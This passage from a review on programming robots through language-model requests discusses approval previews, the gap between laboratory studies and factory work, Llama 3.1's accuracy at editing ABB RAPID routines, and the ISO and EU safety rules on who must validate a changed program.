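The ratings also mostly reflect the ten minutes people spent placing batteries after the programming, so they are weak evidence of how demanding it was to write the request and check the result. A fairer test would have people place the same batteries at all four stations in both conditions, and compare the work of getting the program by typing a request with the work of getting it the usual way.

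The approval step is more relevant to fault-finding. Before the arm moved, ordinary software checked the syntax of the new code and displayed the sequence of movements and the number of repetitions as text. The participant could then approve the program. The software produced this preview directly from the code, so it should have matched the program.

However, the preview was not easy to read, because it consisted of coordinates and the user had to work out which part of the job each one referred to. Trapero and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest adding a 3D animation.

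Participants needed 1.2 requests on average, so at least a few had to ask again. The researchers do not report whether those people noticed the problem in the preview, or whether anyone approved a wrong sequence. The check was also much simpler than most, because participants only asked to add two stations to a familiar cycle.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The table compares typical study conditions with those a worker might face. The last column is a judgement about the probable effects, which these studies did not test.

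| Condition | In the studies | At work | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Beads, toy fruit or simulated objects | Chemicals, glass, medicines, sharp tools | Mistakes cost more, which gives people a reason to check |
| Scene | Objects in known positions | Colleagues move things and bring new ones | A program that worked yesterday can fail today |
| Help | A researcher close by or on a call | A busy colleague, or nobody | People get stuck more often or guess |
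| Experience | Usually one session | Months of use | Requests improve, but checking may become careless |
| Pressure | Time limits, but nothing depends on the result | Customers and colleagues are waiting | People may accept a program too soon |
| Later use | The program ends with the session | Other people reuse and change it | Old assumptions turn into faults |

Some of these differences may make the studies too pessimistic. A worker would have time to practise and would usually know what the finished job should look like. RoboCritics also limited each task to ten minutes, which may be less time than people would have at work, where they could return to a difficult program later in the day.

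Mistakes at work have more serious consequences, which could also affect people in different ways. A pharmacist who has to throw away an expensive batch would probably check the next program more carefully. But people might also stop using the system after an early failure, and a single-session study would miss this.

### Working conditions in two factories

*Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of several assistants over two years at two European detergent factories. The assistants helped operators record and find solutions to machine problems. They did not program robots, so the study serves only as a comparison, but it gives some idea of what happens to careful procedures on a busy shift.

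The factories ran day and night in eight-hour shifts, usually with two operators on each production line. The researchers collected 251 comments from 40 operators, managers and technicians. They began with spoken conversations over a headset, but the noise interfered and the headset became uncomfortable, so they built a text version for the next phase. A robot system that relies on speech could have the same problems in a noisy factory.

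Operators often skipped or rushed jobs that they thought unimportant. For example, they were supposed to turn over a card when they finished a small maintenance job, but one operator said the cards "are frequently turned around without the task being completed." Operators could easily press a button to approve a robot program without checking it too, and the computer would then record the program as checked.

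Operators and managers disagreed about the reasons. Some operators said running the line left no time for reports, while managers saw people standing idle. Either way, operators wanted to spend as little time as possible with the assistant and enter only the necessary details. SHRIMP's participants ran nearly eight simulations on average when they could edit the plan, but people on a busy shift might run only one.

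Keeping information up to date was another problem. One operator said the standard working instructions dated from 2003 or 2004. Another said products change and the factory sometimes modifies its machines. A saved robot program can go out of date for the same reasons. If the factory switches to a taller bottle, the old program may still run but knock the bottle over.

Participants also asked who should approve changes. In one group session, someone suggested that an engineer confirm changes to machine settings. A manager warned that wrong answers from the assistant could put safety at risk. The researchers ask who would be accountable if an assistant passed on one worker's bad advice to another. A shared library of robot programs would raise the same question.

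Workers' favourable comments may need to be read with even more caution than those made in a laboratory. Kernan Freire and colleagues suggest that workers may not feel safe opposing a new tool openly. The workers' council had approved cameras that tracked people's positions, but somebody covered one with a sticker. A camera that helps a robot find objects could cause similar worries if it also films the people beside it.

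The study is good evidence about factory conditions. Although the project lasted two years, each test took between ten minutes and three hours, so the study provides little evidence of how one person's habits change with long use.

### Changing programs that already exist

Most user studies ask people to write a new program, but companies often need to adapt an old one. That program may be in a language that the robot's manufacturer invented, such as RAPID for ABB's industrial robots. Companies tend to keep their RAPID programs secret, so language models have had few examples to learn from.

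Fares and Herbold (2025), in *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could edit RAPID programs from AKE Technologies, a company that builds production systems. They ran the model on local hardware to protect the company's code. No end users took part, so the results are only about the model.

The model had to make three kinds of change to 1,720 simple movement routines, with ten attempts at each. It had to change a setting such as the speed, add an intermediate movement, or reverse a route. The prompts contained AKE's rules and worked examples.

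The researchers report an "accuracy" of 84% to 99%, but they counted a routine as a success if at least one of its ten attempts was correct. The table shows their results for English prompts. The last column gives the possible range of accuracy for a single attempt, calculated from the other two columns. It is a range because a routine with mixed results could have succeeded in one to nine of its ten attempts.

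| Change | At least one attempt correct | All ten correct | A single attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | 99.4% | 74.1% | 77% to 97% |
| Add a movement | 92.0% | 39.9% | 45% to 87% |
| Reverse a route | 83.7% | 52.9% | 56% to 81% |

Counting a task as solved when one of ten attempts succeeds makes sense if software can reject the bad attempts. Fares and Herbold wrote such a checker based on AKE's strict coding rules. A worker without one would get a single answer and have to judge it alone.

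Some of the mistakes would be hard for a newcomer to notice. When a position had a long name, the model sometimes changed another setting, often the speed, to match it. When it reversed a route, it sometimes left out an intermediate movement that AKE's rules require when the arm leaves its home position. The resulting program might run, but along a path the company didn't intend.

The language of the request also mattered. With German prompts, the share of reversed routes that were correct in all ten attempts fell from 52.9% to 27.7%. PRAISE had no apparent difficulty with Italian, but its model only had to fill in a form. A major attraction of these systems is that people can use their own language, so researchers should test this on harder tasks too. Llama 3.1 is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes in either language.

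A skill library can spare users from dealing with RAPID, but somebody has to maintain one for each make of robot, and old programs written without one still need changing. AKE's developers doubted that automating such simple edits would save much time. They were more interested in having a model read the production schedules and work out which routines needed changing.

### Who has to validate a changed program?

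A safety assessment of the robot alone does not cover every program that workers might write for it. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 10218-2, 2025) defines a "robot application" as the robot with its tools, workpieces, supporting equipment and task program, so a new program changes part of the application.

The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because whether people can work safely beside an arm depends on the whole application. An arm that stops when it touches somebody could still cut them if its program made it pick up a blade. Gargioni and colleagues are less cautious, and treat the avoidance of dangerous collisions as a built-in feature of collaborative robots.

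The ISO standard covers workplaces that are closed to the public, including laboratories and pharmaceutical sites. It does not cover household products, service robots that the public can encounter, or aids for people with physical impairments, so it does not apply to Temi's exhibition tours or Obi's meals. It also excludes hazards from processing materials such as food or medicines. A program that reused a pipette tip could meet the standard and still contaminate a sample, so someone who knows the laboratory's work needs to check the program separately.

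Much of the standard is for integrators, the companies that combine a robot with other equipment for a particular job. But it says the organisation using the robot can also take on other roles. A pharmacy whose staff write new programs may be doing part of an integrator's work without realising it. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says the integrator has to supply a handbook explaining the installation's intended use and limits. The handbook would be a sensible place to say which kinds of program the staff may write.

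European law sets a threshold for when a change makes somebody legally responsible as a manufacturer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) calls such a change a "substantial modification". It applies in full from 20 January 2027, according to Fabrico's *EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. A change to a machine already on the market or in use has to meet all of these conditions:

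- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A substantial modification can be digital, so a new program could count as one. The person or company that makes the modification must assess whether the machine meets the safety requirements and declare that it does. If an employee wrote the program at work, this duty would presumably fall on the employer. The regulation exempts private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use. It also excludes machinery specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories, so some prototypes may be exempt from duties that would apply to a similar machine in a pharmacy.

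Changing PRAISE's mixing time from 60 to 120 seconds would not meet the definition, because the system's makers planned for users to do that. A program that made an arm carry a scalpel past an open bench might meet it, if the bench then needed a light barrier connected to the robot's safety controls. Many new programs would probably not meet it, for example because the arm took a new route within an area the manufacturer had already assessed, but they could still be dangerous.

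Somebody therefore has to judge whether each new program adds a risk, and the person who asked for it may not be able to. In the RoboCritics study, people left several kinds of hazard in their programs even when automatic checks pointed them out. A fixed template makes the judgement easier because its makers can examine the full range of programs in advance. The makers of a system such as Alchemist, in which the model writes Python, can't foresee everything a user might request.

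The makers of a more flexible system could set limits on speed, force and working area in the robot's safety controls, where neither the user nor the model could change them. They could then assess the robot at those limits rather than assess each program. A worker's program might still ruin a batch of capsules, but it would be less likely to injure anyone.
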